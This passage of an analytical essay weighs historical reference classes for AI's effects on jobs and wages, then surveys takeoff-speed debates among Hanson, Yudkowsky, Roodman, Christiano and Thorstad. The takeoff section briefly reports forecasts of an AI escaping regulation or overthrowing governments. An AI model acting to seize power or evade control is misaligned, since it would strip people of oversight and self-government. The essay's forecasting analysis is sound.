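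Capital also cannot move as freely as the model assumes. A hospital ward cannot become a data center, so existing equipment would stay with workers until it wore out, and wages would fall more slowly. The effect on wages also depends on the kind of machine. Trammell considers robots that do a person's work with a person's tools. Adding them is like increasing the population, which need not lower wages if the supply of tools grows in proportion. But wages fall if the robots are cheap compared with the tools they use.

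*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labor income can survive even as the share of tasks done by people approaches zero, if their productivity or the capital they work with grows fast enough to compensate. This is the same condition as the one on *A*ₕ, but for an economy that still needs people for some tasks.

If people insist on human judges, priests or musicians, humans will keep those jobs no matter what machines can do. Korinek and Suh call such jobs nostalgic and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects workers to move, much as they once moved from farms to factories, into a "relational sector" where part of the value comes from the person providing the service.

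The evidence on preferences gives this view some support. Economic Forces cites experiments in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent and of AI-made art by 21 percent. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell doubts that such preferences will last. Original Coke's share of the American soda market fell from half to less than a fifth because so many alternatives appeared, and AI could keep inventing products that compete with human services. Preferences measured today, when few alternatives exist, therefore cannot establish whether people will keep favoring human work.

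The two-method model also leaves out resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if such resources are essential, adding AI workers lowers what each additional worker can produce, possibly to less than a person needs to live on. Technological progress could offset this. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital within 25 years, even though some tasks always remain for people.

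### A procedure for choosing a case

The first step is to name the outcome precisely, because different features decide different outcomes. The question "Will AI do to us what the tractor did to horses?" could be about jobs, wages or income. A forecaster can then list the features that caused that outcome in the past, score each case on them, and write down what observation would change their choice of reference class.

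| Outcome | Features that decide it | Where to start | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs in one occupation | Response of demand, and whether machines take all the tasks or only some | Farmers if demand is weak, early typists if it is strong | Sales rising much faster, or more slowly, than prices fall |
| Fortunes of the people who leave it | Ability to move to other work | Telephone operators | Hiring falling at the same time in the jobs they would move to |
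| Average pay for human work | Breadth of substitution, and growth of *A*ₕ relative to *A*ᵣ | Farmers while machines need people, horses once they do not | Equipment per worker falling while investment in unstaffed production grows |

As with structured analogies, the forecaster should finish scoring the cases before drawing a conclusion from the scores. If two cases score about equally well, reporting both forecasts is more honest than averaging them, because an average of the farmer's outcome and the horse's describes neither.

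Suppose someone in 1915 had used this procedure to forecast the number of working horses in 1940. Engines had already taken over railways and were taking over city streets, but tractors could not weed growing corn, so they could do only some of the horse's work on farms. The best precedent would have been the nineteenth century, when the number of horses grew, and the forecaster would have watched for a tractor that could do the remaining jobs. The Farmall, which could cultivate row crops, went on sale in 1924, when American farms still had about 20 million working horses and mules. The forecaster would have corrected the forecast then, after nine years of being wrong and sixteen years before 1940.

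That forecaster would also have needed to know that versatility was the feature to watch, which is much easier to see now. Someone in 1915 might reasonably have watched the price of gasoline or the size of farms instead. Writing the observation down in advance does not prevent this mistake, but it lets other people see what the forecast depends on and argue for a different test.

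## What the three cases predict for jobs and wages

Forecasters who plan to switch reference classes when the evidence changes need to know what each case looks like while it is happening. The table lists what the three cases predict for workers facing AI.

| | If workers follow typists and operators | If they follow farmers | If they follow horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that shrink | Those whose main task the machine takes over | Those in a sector whose customers want little more at lower prices | A few at first, then nearly all |
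| People about to enter those jobs | Find other work at about the same pay | Find work in other sectors | Find that other employers need them less too |
| People already in them | Many over 25 lose pay or stop working | Do well if other sectors are hiring, badly if not | Stay for years at falling pay, then have nowhere to go |
| Total employment | Grows | Grows | Grows for decades, then collapses |
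| Average pay | Rises | Rises | Eventually falls toward upkeep cost |
| Time taken | 40 to 60 years | About a century | About half a century after the peak |

The three cases differ most in their later stages. In all three, machines at first take over some kinds of work, fewer newcomers enter that work, and most of those already doing it continue.

### Why total employment is a weak test

Between 1910 and 1915 the number of horses and mules on American farms rose from 24.0 million to 26.5 million, or about 2 percent a year, although farmers could already buy gasoline tractors. American employment has looked similarly strong since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, or 1.6 percent a year, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most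 exposed to AI. Their sample includes only firms that were in it for the whole period, so its employment grew faster than the national workforce.

Suppose total employment had a 95 percent chance of growing over those years if workers were following typists or farmers, and a 90 percent chance if they were following horses. A forecaster who gave the three cases equal weight at first would, after seeing employment grow, lower the weight on horses only from 33 to 32 percent. Average pay is not a much better early test, because in the two-method wage model it stays flat until unstaffed machines become the better investment.

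Large changes in small groups also have little effect on totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If employment among these exposed young workers grew by 21 percentage points less than it otherwise would have, total employment would be at most 1.2 percent lower.

### Young workers in the United States

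That 21-point difference comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month and ranked their occupations by how many of the tasks a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could help automate. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, so their employment in the exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

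Employers produced the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Young workers have left their jobs less often since 2022, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Telephone companies also adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, and horse breeders by raising fewer foals, so this result fits all three cases.

Growth in other jobs made up for roughly two-thirds of the fall in young people's employment in the exposed occupations. Those occupations employed 57 percent of the age group's workers, so an 11 percent fall reduced the group's total employment by about 6.3 percentage points. Growth of 10 percent in the remaining 43 percent added back about 4.3 points. Overall, the age group's employment fell by 1.9 percent, while employment in every older group grew. For the young women who would have become telephone operators, the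 best estimate is that other jobs made up for the whole loss.

The kind of AI use also matters. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, young people's employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of this kind of use. Where people mostly worked with the model, young people's employment did not show the same decline, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. One would expect this pattern if AI were causing the gap, but the occupations also differ in many other ways.

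### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. They tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusting for other differences between occupations. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

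| Adjusted for | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 |
| How much of the work people do from home | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 points | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which has kept widening long after rates peaked. Rates were an obvious possible explanation because BNP Paribas dates the change in American employment trends to 2023, when rates were high and chatbots were new.

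Education is harder to deal with, because adjusting for the share of graduates removes half the gap, and the rest could be chance. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and occupations exposed to AI were already following a different trend during the pandemic.

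Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Their study covers 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking economies between 2017 and 2025. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, exposure to AI and exposure to working from home each seem to predict the fall when considered alone, but the effect of AI largely disappears when both are in the same analysis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work for the third row of the table, and most of their gap remained. Lambert and Schindler measure hires, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure employment, and the disagreement is still unresolved.

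Studies also disagree about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms have adjusted employment but not base pay, whereas Azar and colleagues found lower pay in exposed jobs and no change in employment. Either result could be an early sign of falling demand for labor, but it is hard to tell which of the three cases workers are following when studies disagree about what has changed.

### France and Canada

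The French evidence looks much like the American evidence. The Banque de France and the business school HEC examined more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The gap is smaller for older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* estimates the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

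Hires in the exposed French occupations are therefore about 22 percent lower than if they had fallen only as much as in the least exposed. This figure is not directly comparable to the American 19 percent, which measures people in work rather than hires. A drop in hiring takes years to reduce the number of workers by the same percentage, especially if fewer people leave. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, the bank's own account, that contract terminations have fallen too, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

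The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's overall effect on employment, because firms still make modest use of AI and too little time has passed. The first layoffs it attributes to AI are mainly in finance and information technology, though some firms use AI as a cover for other reasons. Insee's *Avec l'essor de l'intelligence artificielle générative, l'investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026) finds total employment in computing activities falling in both France and the United States.

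Canadian evidence gives less support to the idea that AI is responsible. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. According to a summary on the immigration website redim.ca, employment in jobs requiring a lot of coding grew overall, but mostly among people aged 30 to 49, and it stagnated among those under 30. Growth was also weaker for less educated workers, which AI does not easily explain, since exposed jobs more often require a degree. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

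A second Statistics Canada study, in November 2026, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes part of the deterioration in young Canadians' job prospects to a slowing economy.

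The Bank of Canada estimates that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people now have more trouble finding work in them. Rates of losing or leaving a job have stayed about the same in exposed and unexposed occupations. The greater difficulty in finding work matches the American and French findings on hiring, but chatbots appeared in late 2022, so they cannot explain all of a rise that began in 2019.

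### More code, but not much more software

Even where AI has clearly raised output per worker, the number of jobs depends on whether customers want more of the product. Programming is the best test case, because AI writes a great deal of code and people disagree about whether demand for programmers will rise, as demand for coal did when steam engines became more efficient, or fall, as demand for farm labor did when farms became more productive.

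MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At those rates, each successive 1 percent increase in coding raised releases by about a quarter of a percent. Work other than writing code evidently holds up most software. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and get it to users, and the programmer who does this is like a farmer whose tractor could plow but not weed.

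Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases. This is weak evidence that demand for software may respond little to supply, as demand for food does. Many programs are free, so downloads don't measure how much more people would buy if prices fell, and companies write much of their software for their own use.

Prices may not fall much in any case. Genre and Parpais report that in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. Over the next three years, firms expected larger productivity gains, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their selling prices. If that is right, customers will have no new reason to buy more, and higher productivity will mean fewer jobs.

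### How much freelance work AI can do

Whether workers can move elsewhere depends on how wide a range of work AI can do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of the few direct measures of this. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects, which clients had paid people to do, at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

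A narrow substitute would probably not score that high. A dial telephone exchange, for example, would have scored zero on every project except connecting calls. The index is similar to a count of how many of a farm horse's jobs a tractor could do in 1930.

It still covers only part of the economy, because remote freelance projects leave out physical work and most caregiving. The client has also usually decided what they want before the project starts. Completing a project is different from holding a job, and Epoch AI found that none of six models met its standard for employees. With a score of 41.3 percent, the agent also fell short of the professional on most projects, so someone has to check every project if the client can't tell in advance which ones will fail.

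The speed of improvement matters at least as much as the level. In thirteen months, the best agent went from matching the professional on about 2.5% of projects to about 40%. Two data points are too few to extrapolate far from, particularly when the remaining projects are probably the hardest. But typists and farmers had decades to respond, and improvement this fast would leave workers much less time if employers acted on it.

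### Better measures than total employment

The best evidence would come from jobs that displaced workers could move into. Hiring in those jobs should grow as it shrinks in exposed ones if workers are like typists, whereas AI should start to reduce hiring in both if they are like horses. In Canada, youth hiring fell in exposed and unexposed jobs together, which looks like the horse's pattern, but a weak economy explains the fall better because AI cannot do most of the unexposed work.

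Data on individual workers are also useful. Researchers had to trace telephone operators individually to learn that established operators over 25 were less likely to be working ten years after dialing arrived, because payroll counts would not have shown this. Tracking how long people who lose exposed jobs search for work, and what their next job pays, would show whether other employers still want them. The Bank of Canada's job-finding rates provide some of this information, but they do not follow each person into a new occupation.

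Entry into training could give earlier warning than employment. American breeders licensed far fewer stallions by the mid-1920s, when most farms still depended on horses. The nearest human equivalent is the return on a long course of study, measured by new graduates' earnings relative to the cost of their course. A fall in only a few subjects would suggest a case like that of the typists. A fall that spread from programming to law, nursing and the skilled trades would be much more worrying, because it would mean that people expected to have few other occupations to move into.

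The remaining measure is investment. The wage model predicts that owners will equip workers less well when machines working alone are more profitable. Total spending on data centers is not enough to test this, because the same computers can help workers or replace them. We would need separate figures for the two uses, which companies do not publish.

### An illustrative update

A forecaster can combine such observations using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight on each case by how likely the observation would be if that case were the right one, then rescales the weights to total 100 percent. The likelihoods below are unmeasured assumptions chosen to show the method.

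The forecaster starts with equal weights and then considers two observations from the evidence above. In the US, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by 10 percent in less exposed occupations, which suggests that other work remains open. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, which suggests that AI is becoming a general substitute.

| | Typists | Farmers | Horses |
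|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Assumed chance of growth in less exposed jobs | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Weight after that observation | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Assumed chance of the rise in the index | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Weight after both | 29% | 29% | 43% |

Growth in other jobs is half as likely under the horse's pattern as under the other two, which lowers the weight on horses from 33 to 20 percent. The rise in the index is three times as likely under the horse's pattern, which then raises the weight to 43 percent. The order of the observations doesn't affect the result.

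The answer depends heavily on the inputs. One could argue that growth in less exposed jobs is equally likely under all three patterns at this stage, since horses also found new work in the nineteenth century, hauling freight to railway stations. The weight on horses would then be 60 percent. If instead the rise in the index were only one and a half times as likely under the horse pattern, the weight would be 27 percent. Someone who started with 10 percent on horses and accepted all the other assumptions would finish at 14 percent.

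The equal starting weights also depend on how the cases are grouped. Typists and farmers differ in how much work disappeared, but in both cases people found other work. Counting them as one pattern raises the starting weight on horses to 50 percent, and the same two observations then raise it to 60. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which grouping to use, so the reference class problem remains.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. The American, French and Canadian studies all describe young people entering work in the same few years, under similar economic conditions and with the same AI systems available. A forecaster who treated them as three independent observations, each half as likely under the horse's pattern as under the other two, would cut the horse's weight from 33 to 6 percent. The studies should change the weight much less than that, because one shared cause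 could explain all their results.

### Current forecasts and their precedents

Few forecasters name a precedent, but most forecasts resemble one of the three cases.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 3 percent more American jobs in 2034 than in 2024 | Typists |
| Forked Lightning | Many clerical jobs disappear, perhaps over half a century, and analysts may be spared | Typists, by name |
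| Deming and colleagues | Any disruption takes decades | Farmers, from the record of occupational change since 1880 |
| Alex Imas | Workers move to services where the person is part of the value | Farmers who moved to factories |
| French firms in Genre and Parpais | Moderately lower employment within three years | Farmers, if prices and sales change little |
| Dario Amodei | Unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent | Operators in cities hit hard by the Depression |
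| Tao Lin | Human employment goes away | Horses |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. A forecast in 1905 that American farms would have more horses in 1915 would have been correct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could likewise be right about 2034 even if Erdil is right that there is about an even chance of full automation by 2040. His forecast is about what machines will be able to do, and wages would depend on what happened next.

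Amodei's forecast and the bureau's would be harder to reconcile within the same decade. Slower hiring alone would raise unemployment gradually. If about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, two-fifths of jobs are exposed, and employers replace none of the retirees in those jobs, openings equal to about 1 percent of the workforce would disappear each year. Unemployment would then take ten years to rise by 10 points, even if nobody who missed out found other work. Unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within a few years would therefore require large-scale dismissals, and the American, French and Canadian figures on people leaving jobs show no general rise in dismissals.

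Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of early exceptions in California, with more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. They make no forecast, but observe that in earlier waves of technology "the generality of human capability" kept people employed and real wages rising. This argument follows the typist and farmer cases, and it depends on people remaining more versatile than machines.

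## Past cases used to forecast how fast AI takes off

AI could push unemployment to 20 percent within a few years only if it improved quickly and employers adopted it quickly. Forecasters argue about that speed using a different set of past cases, including the invention of farming, the origin of life, chess programs and failed prophecies. Their forecasts range from no change to a world economy that doubles every two weeks.

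### Speed in ability and speed in output

Some people use "takeoff speed" to mean how fast AI's abilities grow, and others use it to mean how fast economic growth accelerates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a takeoff of minutes to days as fast and one of decades or centuries as slow, according to AI Impacts, a project that studies past technology for clues about AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

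Even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of less than 4 percent a year (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI can produce a sudden change in output, because AI hardly affects the total until it makes up a large part of the economy. If AI started at about 0.1 percent of world output and quadrupled every year while everything else grew by 3 percent, total growth would barely change at first and then rise sharply.

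| Year | AI output | All other output | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | |
| 1 | 0.4 | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 106 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 109 | 7% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 113 | 19% |
| 5 | 102.4 | 116 | 58% |
| 6 | 409.6 | 119 | 142% |

The first one-year doubling begins about four and a half years in. Total output rises by only two-thirds over the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output grows at the same rate throughout. If AI output tripled each year instead of quadrupling, the takeoff would count as slow.

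Economic output can also lag behind AI ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a very fast takeoff, thinks regulation and slow adoption could keep world output on trend until an AI is powerful enough to ignore them, in which case growth statistics would give no warning.

### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson treats world history as a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model of these modes to estimates of world output over two million years. He then assumed that the next mode would be faster than the industrial one by about the same ratio as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. The table applies this assumption to the doubling times in his preferred model.

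| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Next mode's doubling time if the speed-up repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 15 days |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 16 days |

An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow several million-fold in a year. The three results are close to one another, but there are only three, and one relies on the size of animal brains, which is not a measure of output.

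The forecasts also depend on how the model joins the modes together. Hanson's simpler model adds them up and needs four modes after the growth of brains, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its forecasts of the next mode's doubling time range from about three weeks to four years. The two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

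Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

The preferred model, which forecasts a doubling time of two weeks, implies that industry overtook farming in 2020. If so, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. Output only doubled, so the model was already overestimating growth.

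Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to a similar history without dividing it into growth modes. In his model, growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. Output on such a curve becomes infinite at a specific date, for which Roodman's median estimate is 2047. He doesn't expect infinite output, and he acknowledges that American output per person has grown at a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

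Extrapolations of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same type of curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on November 13, 2026. That day has passed, and population growth has slowed to about 1 percent a year.

Hanson's worked example and Roodman's curve also give different results on Christiano's test. In Hanson's example, a new growth mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its old value in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041. If the effect kept growing by the same factor each year, output would double within one year before it had doubled over any earlier four-year period, so the takeoff would be fast. On Roodman's curve, doublings of about 2.1 and 1.5 years would come before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be slow. Both rely on much of the same data, which for most of history consists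 of output figures that economists inferred from rough population estimates.

### Reference class tennis

In June 2008 Hanson used these growth modes to forecast another jump, and warned readers to expect excuses for why the next jump would be an exception. Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog with him, expected one AI to improve itself rapidly and outgrow everything else. They argued about these forecasts over the next two years.

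Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Outside View's Domain*, imagined Plato arguing that the dead must return to life because sleepers wake, and accusing anyone who points out a difference between sleep and death of ignoring the outside view. Reference classes work for predicting how long it takes to write a textbook or finish Christmas shopping, because similar causes operate each time, but they work much less well across processes with different causes. If two people each think their own reference class is self-evident, they have no way to settle their disagreement unless they argue about causes, where they can at least test some of their claims.

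In 2010 a commenter called taw proposed putting predictions of an intelligence explosion in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world," with an alleged success rate of zero. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, replied with another class to show how easy it was to find one.

| Proposed by | Class | Other members | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Failed prophecies | Nothing much happens |
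| Hanson | Jumps in economic growth | Humans, farming, industry | The whole world economy accelerates |
| Yudkowsky | Changes in how optimization works | The origin of life, the start of human design | One AI quickly outgrows everything else |

Whichever forecast came true, people could say afterwards that its reference class had been the right one. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and preferred vague predictions based on causes.

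Even if taw's class is the right one, it does not justify a probability of zero. By Laplace's rule, after a hundred failed prophecies the next one has a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. The class also groups predictions by how they sound rather than by the evidence for them. Hanson noted that accurate predictions of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

Hanson objected that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He stated his position best in *Foom Debate, Again*, where he described the past jumps as a "useful if weak" starting point. He argued that dozens of factors that affect growth have appeared or become more important over a few million years, but growth has jumped only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, so it probably wouldn't cause a jump by itself. He also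 preferred concepts that economists had already tested on growth to new, untested ones such as "recursive self-improvement."

Hanson's point about untested concepts is sound, because Yudkowsky's class has only two other members, and neither implies a speed for AI. His point about the dozens of factors is weaker. Before 1900, dozens of machines had come into use without reducing the number of horses, and an observer who counted those machines would have learned little about the engines that eventually reduced it. So far, events have favored Hanson's expectation of broad progress over Yudkowsky's expectation that one project would suddenly take the lead. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as an obscure machine in a basement taking over the world in perhaps a weekend, but large companies with closely matched models have led the field. However, self-improving AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in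 mind does not yet exist, so his forecast has not been tested.

### Jumps in past technologies

Researchers can also count how often technologies have improved suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record of 600 units had been rising by two a year and a new machine reached 800 five years later, 100 years of progress would have taken five, a jump of 95 years.

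Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred years. Some of these trends were too irregular for the jump to mean much. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend, and 12 of the trends had at least one such jump. AI Impacts chose trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is probably lower.

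A technology's performance can also jump without an improvement in value for money. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. In the cases closest to AI, it found no jump of more than ten years' progress. The ratings of the best chess programs had none between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition had none when AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular, appeared in 2012, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

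The survey therefore supports gradual improvement in ability, but not strongly. About 1.4 percent of new data points were large, clear jumps, so a forecaster who expects many more advances in AI should allow for one of them being a jump.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records a more direct test between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano, who expected smooth progress, gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Anyone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right about AI progress should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one.

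Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals are weak evidence about AI's progress because, by bad luck, five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent, and AI did not solve it.

Someone who expects AI progress to be smooth can still expect it to be fast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano said in November 2026 that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

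### Steady progress and sudden equivalence

In his 2025 essay *Horses*, Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, explains how smooth improvement can feel like a jump. He writes that engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, and then 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs likewise gained about 50 rating points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90 percent.

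The argument is sound, but several of the figures are off. The horse population fell by about 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, and the decline lasted from 1915 to 1960. In chess, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player needs a lead of about 380 points for an expected score of 90 percent, so falling from 90 to 10 percent takes a change of about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years the grandmaster's expected score would fall only from 81 to 19 percent. The year 2000 also looks too late, since IBM's Deep Blue, though a special-purpose machine, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

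Fifteen years is still quick compared with forty years of steady improvement. But chess is a single task, while farm horses did many jobs. Tractors overtook horses at plowing long before they could weed growing corn, so their decline took 45 years. Jones's pattern should therefore apply best to individual tasks. It would apply to human labor as a whole only if AI caught up with people at many tasks at about the same time.

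### The case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI self-improvement would accelerate for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds up the rest, that hardware will reach physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have tended to produce much smaller gains in ability. His reference class is the history of research, in which steady progress has usually needed more and more effort.

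Computer chips are his best-known example. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed, on average, about 14 percent more researchers than the last.

This example is weaker evidence against a takeoff than it first appears. If AI did the research and each doubling in density doubled the amount of AI research, progress would accelerate, because the effort needed for the next doubling would rise by only 14 percent. Roodman likewise finds that growth can accelerate even while the returns to research are falling. The assumption that doubling density doubles research is generous, however, because chip designers also need factories and experiments.

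Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI did 46 percent of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.9 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. Speed rises slowly until AI can do nearly everything, and then very quickly. Diminishing returns and Jones's sudden equivalence could both occur, at different stages.

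### Test scores and research tasks in 2026

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored below 1 percent. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 percent, according to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). In November ARC Prize reported a score of 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup.

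This fits Jones's pattern well, although it looks like a jump. If we treat each score as a chance of success, the odds were below 1 to 99 in March, about 1 to 6.5 in July and about 2.4 to 1 in November. They rose about fifteenfold every four months, so the underlying improvement may have been steady. The comparison is rough, partly because the July score comes from the test's public puzzles.

The scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. MINT Lab reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent when the software around it kept the model's private reasoning and condensed older material instead of deleting it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. So some of the year's gain may have come from changes in how models are run rather than from better models.

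Research at AI companies is a more direct test of whether AI can speed up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. The odds of success therefore rose less than threefold. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks on the code that runs finished models. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours in September needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning.

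For now, these results support Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. The 46 percent figure also covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it overstates the share of all research that agents can do.

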